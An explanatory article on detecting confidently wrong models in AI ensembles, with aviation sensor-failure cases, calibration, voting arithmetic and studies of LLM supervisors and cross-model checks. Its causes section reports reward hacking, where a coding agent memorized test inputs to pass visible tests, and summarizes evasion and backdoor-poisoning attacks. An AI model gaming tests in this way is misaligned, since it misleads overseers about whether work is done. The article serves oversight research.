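# Detecting a confidently wrong specialist in an ensemble of AI models

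## What a governance layer can see when a specialist is wrong

Some AI systems give the same case to several models or tools, and a further component then accepts one answer, combines them, discards some, or passes the case to a person. Designers do this partly for accuracy and partly for safety, hoping that when one model is wrong, the others' answers will reveal the error. This is hardest when the wrong model gives no sign of uncertainty. Aircraft engineers faced the same problem before designers of language models did, because airliners carry several copies of their important sensors and computers have to choose between their readings.

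### Two flights

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* lists it as Lufthansa flight 1829. The aircraft had three vanes that measured the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if that angle grows too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigator, the recorded value from sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° during the climb, and the value from sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° about a minute later. Sensor 3 kept working.

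Both frozen values were plausible, and they did no harm for some minutes. But the limit falls as the aircraft's Mach number rises. By 08:03:52, when the crew disengaged the autopilot, the limit had fallen to 4.2° and the computed angle was 0.3° above it, so the computers pitched the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended at about 4,000 feet a minute until the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back.

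The computers compared the three sensors and rejected any unit whose value strayed too far from the mean of all three. As long as units 1 and 2 passed that test, the control calculations used only those two, so sensor 3 had no influence on the command that started the descent. A minute later, at 08:04:54, the computers rejected sensor 3 because it differed from the two frozen ones. The onboard fault display also showed a failure message for sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching that unit off if necessary, and the crew tried it, without effect. The technicians did not write that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen until 08:52, after going through the values. The crew switched off unit 2, the control system dropped into a mode with fewer automatic protections (Alternate Law), and the aircraft flew level without the crew having to pull constantly on the stick.

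All three vanes were the same part from the same manufacturer, which examined them with the BFU present and found no contamination or defect that would explain the blockage. A later US safety rule (Federal Register, 2017) cites findings that certain sensors from that manufacturer appear more susceptible to adverse environmental conditions than a competitor's newer design, and requires their replacement. Using three copies of one part protects well against random failures, but much less well against weather that the part cannot withstand.

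Qantas flight 72, six years earlier, had a different kind of failure. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three air-data units on an Airbus A330 sent out false spikes while the other two worked normally. The computers replaced a suspect reading with a stored value for 1.2 seconds, and spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past them. Airbus later closed this gap in the comparison. On the Lufthansa flight, the comparison worked as its designers intended and picked out the wrong sensor.

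### The terms

In an AI system, the counterpart of the sensor is the *specialist*, a model or tool whose output the system combines with others. The *governance layer* decides whether to accept, discount, reject or refer each specialist's output. This use of the term is similar to that in Manifund's *explicit governance is a separate computational problem from prediction*, a funding proposal by the independent researcher Saif Malik that places such a layer between specialist outputs and real-world decisions.

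A governance layer can look for a wrong specialist in three ways. It can use a *diagnostic*, a measurement made on one specialist, such as its past error rate or how unusual its input is. A check for a vane that has stopped moving would be a diagnostic. It can measure *disagreement*, any difference between the outputs of specialists on the same case. It can also use an *outside check*, evidence of correctness that does not come from the specialists, such as a known answer, a test, a physical measurement or a retrieved document. The Lufthansa crew ran an outside check when they compared their indicated airspeed with the handbook's values for pitch and engine power. The check found no problem because airspeed was not the faulty quantity. If none of these methods settles the matter, the layer can *abstain* by declining to answer and referring the case to a person or another system. Alternate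 Law is a rough equivalent, since the computers give up some of their authority to the pilots.

The most obvious diagnostic is *confidence*, the probability that a specialist's output is right, as stated by the specialist or computed from its internals. A specialist is *confidently wrong* when it gives a wrong output with high confidence. Whether confidence is reliable depends on *calibration*. A specialist is calibrated if 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

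A model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and overconfident on another, as results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence matched its accuracy to within 0.1 of a percentage point. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, it stated about 98% confidence on its most confident answers but got only about 82% of them right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it succeeded on 10.3%. A confidence threshold that works on portraits may therefore be useless on conjectures. A designer also can't simply pick the most accurate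 specialist and trust its stated confidence, because *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it ranks cases well. Khaitan and colleagues found that their overconfident model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it later resolved. The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. A specialist that gives 82% confidence on every answer and is right 82% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for right and wrong answers. If another specialist gives 99% whenever it is right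 and 98% whenever it is wrong, its confidence is far too high on every error, but the AUROC is 1, and a governance layer with its threshold set between those two values could catch every mistake.

### Three causes of a confident error

A specialist can be confidently wrong because it has a fault, because it competently pursues something other than what its users asked for, or because an adversary has interfered with it. The cause matters to a governance layer because each one leaves different traces.

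A fault is a breakdown in the specialist or its inputs. It often shows up in the specialist's own record as a value that stops changing, an impossible jump, or an output that no longer fits the unit's other outputs. A governance layer can detect these signs only if someone has built a test for them. On the Qantas flight, the ATSB explains, the faulty unit flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent its spiking air data to other systems as valid. The unit had built-in tests for almost every potential problem, but not for this type. Disagreement with other specialists is also a good sign of a fault, as long as the same cause has not affected them.

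A specialist with a misaligned objective is still functioning, so a diagnostic that looks for signs of malfunction will find none. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that, in new surroundings, still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an exact definition. In the new setting, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. If the system lacks that capability, the failure is an ordinary one of competence. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

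When a specialist is wrong, a governance layer may see a gap between the measure the specialist was optimizing and a second measure of the same task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap on 30 programming tasks. The coding agent is given a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. For a database, one test might select rows and another might join two tables. A hidden set of tests combines these features in ways the specification already requires, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

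Visible scores were nearly perfect for every agent, so a governance layer with only those scores would have had almost no way to tell good programs from bad. The hidden tests separated them sharply. Claude Code, a widely used agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

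Zhao and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gap to reward hacking, that is, scoring well on the measure without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking, and counts a program as a hack only when a monitor finds values copied from the tests or hardcoded answers. Some of the gap in the *SpecBench* results may also reflect a lack of ability, since weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if some of them could not build the larger program. The gap is therefore strong evidence that the output is wrong, but weaker evidence of why. It is enough to justify rejecting the output, but not to decide whether to trust the same agent again.

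An adversary differs from both because it can manipulate the traces themselves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two ways to do this in its taxonomy of attacks. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the input at the time of use, often so slightly that a person would not notice. In backdoor poisoning, the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to chosen inputs. Only a small set of targets is affected, so the specialist's past error rate can look excellent until a targeted case arrives. An adversary can also manipulate confidence. An early evasion method searched directly for inputs that a classifier would misjudge with maximum confidence.

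Other specialists may not help either. Attacks built on one model often transfer to another, apparently because separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries, so an adversary can create an error that several specialists share. The NIST taxonomy describes a similar system, a commercial phishing-page detector that combined several models and passed uncertain pages to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, most made with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring. Abstention worked on those attacks, but the sample would not include any page that the detector had confidently misclassified.

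### Three specialists and a yes-or-no question

To see how much harm shared mistakes do, first suppose that three specialists answer yes or no, are each right 90% of the time, and err independently. All three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%. Exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for any one specialist. When the vote splits two to one, the majority is right nine times in ten, so rejecting the odd one out is a sensible rule if errors are independent.

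Now suppose that 5% of cases are a *shared blind spot*, a kind of case on which all three specialists make the same mistake, that they err independently on the remaining cases, and that each is still 90% accurate overall. Each specialist's error rate *e* on the remaining cases must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95*e* = 0.10, so *e* is about 5.3%.

| Outcome | Independent errors | 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
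| All three right | 72.90% | 80.78% |
| Two right, one wrong | 24.30% | 13.46% |
| One right, two wrong | 2.70% | 0.75% |
| All three wrong | 0.10% | 5.01% |
| **Majority wrong** | **2.80%** | **5.76%** |

Each specialist is as accurate as before, but the majority is wrong about twice as often, and *unanimous errors*, where every specialist gives the same wrong answer, are fifty times as common. The panel also looks more reliable from outside because it is unanimous in 86% of cases, up from 73%.

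A governance layer could treat a split vote as a warning and a unanimous vote as safe. With independent errors, 96% of wrong majorities come from split votes, compared with 25% of right ones, and the warning has an AUROC of 0.86. With the blind spot, the figures are 13% and 14%, and the AUROC falls to 0.49, which is about chance.

The governance layer cannot distinguish unanimous errors from unanimous correct answers by counting yes votes. If all three specialists rightly answer yes on one case and wrongly answer yes on another, the count is 3 both times, so any rule that uses only the count must treat the two cases alike. To send the unanimous errors to a person, the layer would have to send every unanimous vote, which is 86% of the work, and 94% of those votes would be right. Adding specialists with the same blind spot does not help, because the majority would still be wrong in at least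 5% of cases. Comparing graded scores has the same weakness, since an error common to all the scores cancels out of the differences between them. Real specialists may not share a blind spot this completely, but tests of separately built programs and of language models find that their errors overlap more than chance would predict.

An outside check can find errors that the votes don't reveal. If someone compared 100 randomly chosen unanimous votes with known answers, about six would be wrong on average. If the models' errors were independent, only about one in 730 unanimous votes would be wrong.

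## Two supervisors tested on failing specialists: MAVS-GC and a language model above a diagnostic tool

A governance layer that only counts votes ignores useful information, such as which specialist has been unreliable lately and which has received damaged input. MAVS-GC (Multi-Adaptive Vetting System – Governance Core), Saif Malik's proposal introduced above for separating governance from prediction, tries to use that information. Malik has developed the system alone, without outside funding.

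### How MAVS-GC works

AInauten News' *Show HN* (2026), a short summary of Malik's June announcement, lists five steps for the layer: evaluating the specialists, combining the diagnostic signals, adjusting trust in each specialist, applying a bounded correction, and recording the decision for later audit.

Malik's proposal contains no formulas, but an invented example shows how its steps could work. Suppose three models predict whether loan applicants will repay, and a software update starts sending one of them incomes in cents instead of dollars. When the layer evaluates the specialists, it detects that this model's inputs are far outside their usual range and that its answers have drifted from those of the other two. Either change alone might be harmless, but the two together suggest a fault, so the layer cuts the model's weight from a third to a tenth. A bound on the correction limits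 how far the layer can move the final answer. This limit is sensible because the layer may be wrong about which specialist has failed, as the Lufthansa computers were when they rejected their only working sensor. If the case still looks doubtful, the layer can reject the output or pass it to a person.

Malik reports that MAVS-GC was competitive with other methods on clean data but not generally better. A test of reproducibility and stability gave stronger results under corruption than on clean data. In the robustness tests, MAVS-GC had an accuracy of 85.30% and an "unsafe acceptance" rate of 0.45% under high corruption, which AInauten News puts at level 0.6 and above. Malik's baseline ensembles had 43.24% accuracy and 67.61% unsafe acceptance. When specialists failed, MAVS-GC had 89.95% accuracy and 1.35% unsafe acceptance, but Malik gives no baseline for that condition.

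These differences are very large but hard to interpret, because Malik's proposal on Manifund does not define unsafe acceptance, name the baseline ensembles or explain how Malik corrupted the data. It mentions public GitHub repositories for the benchmarks but links to none of them.

If 43.24% of a baseline ensemble's outputs were right, at most 56.76% could be both wrong and accepted, but Malik reports an unsafe acceptance rate of 67.61%. The 43.24% and 67.61% must therefore have different denominators, or come from different baselines or different outputs. Perhaps unsafe acceptance is the share of *wrong* outputs that the system accepted. In that case the baselines rejected about a third of their errors. They must then have had some way to reject an output, because an ensemble that always answers would score 100%.

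### Why unsafe acceptance needs a second number

Even with a clear definition, unsafe acceptance would be hard to interpret without the share of outputs that the layer accepted. In an invented example, 850 of 1,000 outputs are right and 150 are wrong, and unsafe acceptance is defined in the natural way, as the number of wrong outputs accepted divided by 1,000.

| Governance layer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Unsafe acceptance | Errors among accepted outputs |
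|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 850 | 150 | 15% | 15% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | none accepted |
| Accepts one in 30 at random | 28 | 5 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Detects most errors | 800 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The layer that rejects everything gets a perfect score but is useless. The random layer cannot detect errors, but it gets the same score as a layer that detects nearly all of them. The two layers differ in *over-rejection*, which means rejecting correct outputs. The random layer rejects 822 correct outputs and the good layer rejects 50.

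Changing the denominator doesn't solve the problem. As a share of the 150 wrong outputs, unsafe acceptance is 3.3% for both the random layer and the good one, and still zero for the layer that rejects everything. As a share of accepted outputs, it does distinguish the random layer from the good one, but a layer could get a rate of zero by accepting only the ten easiest cases.

MAVS-GC's 85.30% accuracy does not rule out over-rejection, because the acceptance rate it implies depends on how Malik counted refusals. If refusals count against accuracy, MAVS-GC accepted 85.30% of outputs correctly and 0.45% wrongly, or 85.75% in all, which would be an excellent result. If Malik calculated accuracy only over accepted outputs, then 14.70% of those were wrong. Those errors made up just 0.45% of all outputs, so the layer must have accepted only about 3% of outputs. Under specialist failure, the same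 two calculations give acceptance rates of 91% and 13%, respectively.

One likely failure Malik's proposal lists is that the governance mechanisms reduce unsafe acceptances "only by over-rejecting too aggressively". Malik also warns that the result may be specific to the benchmark, that MAVS-GC may handle corrupted tables of data but not frontier models, that some domains may need other diagnostics or thresholds, and that the architecture may need more resistance to adversaries. As of June 2026, Malik had planned but not yet run the adversarial tests, the cross-domain tests, and an ablation study that would remove one component at a time to find out which ones produce the effect.

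The main gap is that the published figures for MAVS-GC do not separate specialist failures that are easy to catch from those that are hard. A specialist that returns plausible and consistent wrong answers, as the frozen vanes did, is much harder to catch than one that returns nothing or random noise. MAVS-GC is a reasonable design, but so far its numbers are weak evidence that it can detect a confidently wrong specialist.

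### A language model above a fault classifier

An experimenter can measure over-rejection by recording what happens to right outputs as well as wrong ones. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, October 2026) does this for a different kind of supervisor, a language model that receives an industrial diagnostic tool's answer and makes the final decision.

The main experiment used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Twenty-five runs came from normal operation and 25 from each of five faults, such as the loss of a feed stream or a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. Kim trained the specialist, a simple statistical classifier called a logistic regression, on 300 other runs. Kim then tested seven language models as the supervisor, one at a time. Each read a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and definitions of the six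 possible diagnoses, then chose one. This kind of supervisor makes its own diagnosis as well as judging the specialist's.

Kim gave each model every run three times: with the evidence alone, with the same prompt again, and with an added line stating the specialist's diagnosis. The second prompt, the *paired repeat*, is needed because a language model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same and the model is at the setting meant to remove randomness. If a model abandons 15% of its right answers after seeing a wrong diagnosis, but 10% when the original prompt is repeated, only 5 percentage points are due to the diagnosis.

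On their own, the language models were right in 64.67% of cases on average. Seeing the specialist's diagnosis raised this to 77.43%, which was still 5.9 points below the specialist's own accuracy of 83.33%. The size of that loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.0 points. Picking the correct answer whenever either source had it would have given 92.76%. Kim had chosen this specialist partly because it made enough errors for a language model to correct, so other specialists may leave less room for improvement.

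### Ignoring a right specialist and copying a wrong one

The seven models, with 150 runs each, give 1,050 cases. In 295 of them, the specialist was right and the unaided model was wrong. The supervisor failed to adopt the correction in 140 of these (47.5%). In another 99 cases, the unaided model was right and the specialist was wrong. The supervisor failed to keep its own correct answer in 15 of these (15.2%). Across these 394 cases, the final answer was right 239 times. A rule that always followed the specialist would have been right 295 times.

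In another 76 cases, both sources were wrong, so choosing between their answers could not have helped. The supervisor's final answer was wrong in 73 of them.

But the supervisors sometimes copied the specialist's errors, and the paired repeat shows that this was not chance. In the 99 cases where the model had been right and the specialist wrong, the model never switched to the specialist's label when Kim simply asked again. When Kim added the specialist's diagnosis, it switched to that label in 14 cases. Averaged over the seven models, adoption of the specialist's exact wrong label rose by 16.4 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 22.6). A match on the exact label is better evidence of deference than a change from right to wrong, because a model that was just unstable could have switched to any of five wrong labels.

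The averages hide very different supervisors. The counts and accuracies below come from Kim's results for each model.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Right corrections accepted | Own right answers kept | Accuracy with specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 | 74.7% |
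| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 | 84.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest diagnostic accuracy on its own but the highest final accuracy, because it copied the specialist almost every time. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the specialist's corrections, yet its final accuracy was less than one point lower because its own diagnoses were as accurate as the specialist's. Neither model was good at detecting the specialist's errors. Final accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of a governance layer, since a supervisor can score well by always deferring to a good specialist or by always keeping its own diagnoses when those are good.

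GLM-5.3 came closest to telling right corrections from wrong ones. It accepted about half of the right corrections and none of the wrong ones, although its final accuracy was only 72.0%. But 15 cases are few, and of the 99 cases in which only the language model was right, 94 were normal runs that the specialist had reported as faults. A model could do well on those by keeping its answer whenever it saw nothing unusual in the data.

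The supervisors also lacked a useful diagnostic, the specialist's error rate for each class. The specialist raised a false alarm on 14 of the 25 normal runs, while the unaided language models did so in only 4.6% of their judgments on the same runs. A governance layer with those error rates could have learned to doubt the specialist's fault reports when the language model saw a normal run, and to follow the specialist more readily in other cases. Kim's prompt gave only the specialist's label, without its confidence or past accuracy, and described that label as "not itself physical evidence". Kim acknowledges that this wording may have encouraged the models to discount the label. The experiment is a fair test of a language model that has to judge from disagreement and its own reading of the case, but not of the layer Malik proposes, which has a proper set of diagnostics.

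Kim tried two changes to the prompt, and neither improved accuracy. Kim first told the models that both sources were fallible, that they should pick the diagnosis better supported by the evidence, and that they should not automatically defer to either source. Wrongly abandoned answers fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and average accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. Kim then also showed each model its own earlier diagnosis. No model abandoned a right answer, but together they missed 215 of the 295 corrections, and accuracy fell to 72.2%.

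That last prompt is the least accurate of the three, but it would rank best if supervisors were scored only on how often they copied a wrong specialist, with 0 out of 99. Judging a governance layer by unsafe acceptance alone has the same flaw. Both scores reward a supervisor for ignoring its specialists, and neither penalizes it for rejecting their correct answers.

More computation improved the models' own diagnoses more than it helped them choose whether to follow the specialist. Kim raised the reasoning setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, for four of the models. Their unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with the specialist rose by only 2.2 points, and the interval for that smaller gain includes zero.

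Trusting a specialist too much can be at least as dangerous as ignoring it. Kim cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which agents often adopted corrupted search results, code and delegated answers, sometimes after noticing the conflict. Kim also cites Kumar and Chopra's finding that models comply more as a source's stated authority rises, which could matter in medical teams where some models hold senior roles. Kim's experiments do not explain why models trust advice too much in some settings and too little in others. None of them included a hostile specialist, which could choose its errors to suit the supervisor's habits.

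### Evidence that the supervisor can check

In a separate experiment on vibration recordings from machine bearings, Kim found one change that made models harder to mislead. Kim wrote deliberately wrong advice and attributed it to an engineer who had inspected the equipment. One version of the evidence was a general summary of the vibration. The other added the frequencies at which damage to each part of the bearing should show up, and the strength of the signal there. In one case, damage to the outer ring should have appeared at 107.3 Hz, and the recording had a peak near that frequency at more than 23 times the background level. A model can use these physical measurements as an outside check on the engineer's suspicion.

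Kim compared only cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both the general summary and the more specific evidence. After subtracting the changes in the paired repeat, wrong advice overturned an average of 34.1% of these right answers with the general summary and 9.5% with the more specific evidence. Six of the seven models improved and one stayed the same. The extra physical information probably explains the improvement, because regrouping the chemical plant's existing measurements by subsystem gave no such benefit.

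On another set of bearings, the same kind of evidence led models that received no advice to report a fault almost every time. Their false alarms on healthy bearings rose from 26.1% to 87.5%, while missed faults fell from 48.3% to 0.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.0% to 51.4%. A maintenance team would learn little from these alarms, since most healthy bearings triggered them too.

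## A second model that reads the first model's answer

The language models in Kim's experiments had to make their own diagnosis and then choose between it and the specialist's. A governance layer can use a second model more simply, as an alarm. The second model reads the first model's answer, and the layer measures how improbable that answer is under the second model.

### Why a model's own uncertainty is not enough

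A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *entropy* of these probabilities is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and high when many tokens share it. Average entropy over an answer is a common diagnostic, and it can detect errors that occur when the model lacks the relevant knowledge and no answer is much more probable than the others.

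Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, argue that a model's own probabilities cannot expose its confident errors, because a confident model has low entropy whether it is right or wrong. Better calibration would not change this, because even a well-calibrated model can give the same confidence to right and wrong answers.

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

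Gorbett and Jana's alternative, *cross-model perplexity*, uses the second model's probabilities instead. For an answer of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the second model gives to the answer's first token, *p*₂ is the probability it gives to the second token after reading the first, and so on. The result is 1 if every token had a probability of 100%, and it rises as the tokens become less probable.

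In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "1942" when asked what year the US entered the Second World War. The right year is 1941. Suppose the answer has three tokens, "in", "19" and "42", and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.01. The logarithms are −0.223, −0.105 and −4.605, which average −1.645, so the perplexity is exp(1.645), or 5.18. If the answer had ended in "41", and the second model had given that token 0.9, the perplexity would have been 1.16. The first model's own perplexity can be low even on the wrong answer. If it gave "in", "19" and "42" probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, its perplexity would be 1.13.

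The check takes little compute because the second model reads the question and answer in a single pass and generates no text. The same pass also yields *cross-model entropy*, the average entropy of the second model's next-token predictions across the answer. It measures how uncertain those predictions are, regardless of which tokens the first model chose. Cross-model entropy would probably miss the mistake about the war, since the second model put 90% on "41" and its entropy there is low. But perplexity can raise a false alarm over wording, such as when the second model gives a high probability to "United Kingdom" and the answer is "Britain". Gorbett and Jana report that cross-model entropy is less sensitive to such differences, and it did better than perplexity when models answered questions from a supporting passage.

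### Results with small models

The experiments covered seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters each. In every pair, one model answered up to 2,000 questions and the other read the answers. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions), and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems that models solve in written steps). The table gives the mean AUROC over all pairs.

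| Benchmark | Pairs | First model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 14 | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 15 | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 15 | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

The second model helped most on MMLU. OLMo-7B's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing, while cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.896 when Qwen-7B read the same answers. When Llama-3-8B read OLMo-7B's answers, perplexity averaged nine times higher on questions that only OLMo-7B got wrong than on the rest. The rest included questions that both models got wrong, so this method, too, misses most unanimous errors.

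The gain on GSM8K was small. One likely reason is that averaging dilutes a single bad step. If a 100-token solution has 99 tokens with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.01, its perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had probability 0.9. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because scoring only the final number gave a lower mean AUROC on eight pairs (0.618) than scoring the full solution (0.663).

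Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the two final answers worked far better on GSM8K, with a mean AUROC of 0.898. This takes more computation, and it may make the first model unnecessary. Qwen-7B solved 90% of these problems, so a designer who has already run it could use its answer.

Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct was much less useful than measuring cross-model perplexity. On MMLU, across pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points, the probability the second model gave to "yes" had a mean AUROC of 0.518, compared with 0.749 for cross-model perplexity.

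### Where the second model made things worse

Cross-model perplexity did worse than the first model's own entropy on 3 of the 15 MMLU pairs. The largest drop in AUROC was from 0.720 to 0.584, when OLMo-7B read Mistral-7B's answers. On TriviaQA with a passage, it did worse on 9 of 14 pairs, including all six pairs of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers, the AUROC was 0.421, against 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy.

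Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to models that share the same gaps in knowledge. Shared gaps would lower the AUROC towards 0.5, but not normally below it, where right answers look more suspect than wrong ones. Mistral-7B's perplexity on its own answers, which involves no second model, had an even worse AUROC of 0.301. Perplexity itself is probably part of the problem, because it penalizes unusual wording.

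OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B, the best pair on MMLU, show the same problem. On TriviaQA with a passage, this pair's cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.466, while its cross-model entropy had 0.843. A designer therefore needs some questions with known answers from the intended task to choose between the two measures, although the method's main attraction is that it doesn't require known answers.

### Different training or greater ability

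On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between the two models barely correlated with how well cross-model perplexity worked (0.12, which could easily be due to chance). Gorbett and Jana conclude that on such questions, different training matters more than a stronger second model, since models from different families make different confident errors. On TriviaQA, a larger gap did help (a correlation of 0.63), presumably because the second model needs to have learned facts that the first one hasn't.

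Their results for individual MMLU pairs suggest another explanation. Qwen-7B was better than Llama-3-8B at catching the errors of Qwen-0.5B, a smaller model from its own family (AUROC 0.841 against 0.749). Llama-3-8B was better than Qwen-7B at catching Llama-1B's errors (0.817 against 0.786). A second model from a different family had no advantage in either case, but the second model's own accuracy mattered a great deal. The AUROC was at least 0.694 in all 11 pairs where the second model scored above 60% on MMLU, and at most 0.584 in the other four. A second model apparently has to be good at the task, but it need not be much better than the first.

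Gorbett and Jana did not test any pair in which the second model was less accurate than the first. Such a pair would probably raise many false alarms. Suppose the first model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the second is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 32% of questions, and the first model would be right on 89% of those.

### Learning from disagreement among several models

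Another common test of confidence is to ask the same model several times and trust it if the answers match. This *self-consistency* check misses any error that the model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with other models of similar size. Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity in meaning of 0.98 to each other, but only 0.40 to the other models' answers. Self-consistency gives an uncertainty of 0.02. The gap between the two similarities adds 0.58, for a total of 0.60.

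One study tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Disagreement with the other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, even among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least. Some earlier systems consult other models only when the first one is unsure, so they would not run the comparison on these cases.

With the same number of sampled answers, the combined score had a higher average AUROC than self-consistency on every benchmark. On a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models. An AUROC of 0.58 is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

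Disagreement was less useful on datasets where the models had different strengths. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how much more accurate a perfect selector would be than the best single model. A perfect selector always picks a model that is right, if there is one. The larger this gain, the worse cross-model disagreement tended to be at identifying errors (a correlation of −0.72). If only one model can answer a question, the others' wrong answers make its right answer look suspect. This is a problem for an ensemble of specialists, because designers often choose specialists for their different strengths.

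A governance layer can instead learn from past cases how much weight to give disagreement. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a system that does this for medical images. The system averages the probabilities from three or five classifiers, then computes the average's entropy and its highest probability for any diagnosis. A small network learns from labelled cases which combinations of these two values tend to accompany an error. The system refers a new case to a person if the predicted chance of error is above a threshold.

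Across twelve datasets, DEGRE reduced the average area under the risk-coverage curve by 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. The curve plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases the system accepts, so a smaller area is better. Some of the evidence is weak. On one set of head scans, the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089, but the test probably used only about 30 images, since every rejection rate for that set is a multiple of 1/30.

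The entropy is calculated from the classifiers' average probabilities, so it can't distinguish disagreement from shared uncertainty, although the paper describes it as a measure of disagreement. If two classifiers give a disease probabilities of 1% and 99%, the average is 50%, the same as if both gave 50%. With only two possible diagnoses, the highest average probability determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information. If every classifier confidently gives the same wrong diagnosis, both numbers look as they would if the diagnosis were right. The network also depends on its labelled cases, and Nguyen Hong and colleagues warn that a shift in the data can harm it.

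### When the lone specialist is right

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign of error. That inference would often have been wrong in a comparison that the software security firm Echo published in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source packages for vulnerabilities, then reduced their 446 initial findings to 121 distinct potential issues. One issue was flagged by all three models, 20 were flagged by two models, and 100 were flagged by only one model each.

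A majority vote would have thrown out those 100. Yet when Echo ran automated tests to try to demonstrate 55 findings that the models had rated High or Critical, the tests succeeded for 42. The package maintainers had not confirmed these 42, but a working demonstration is a much stronger outside check than another model's vote.

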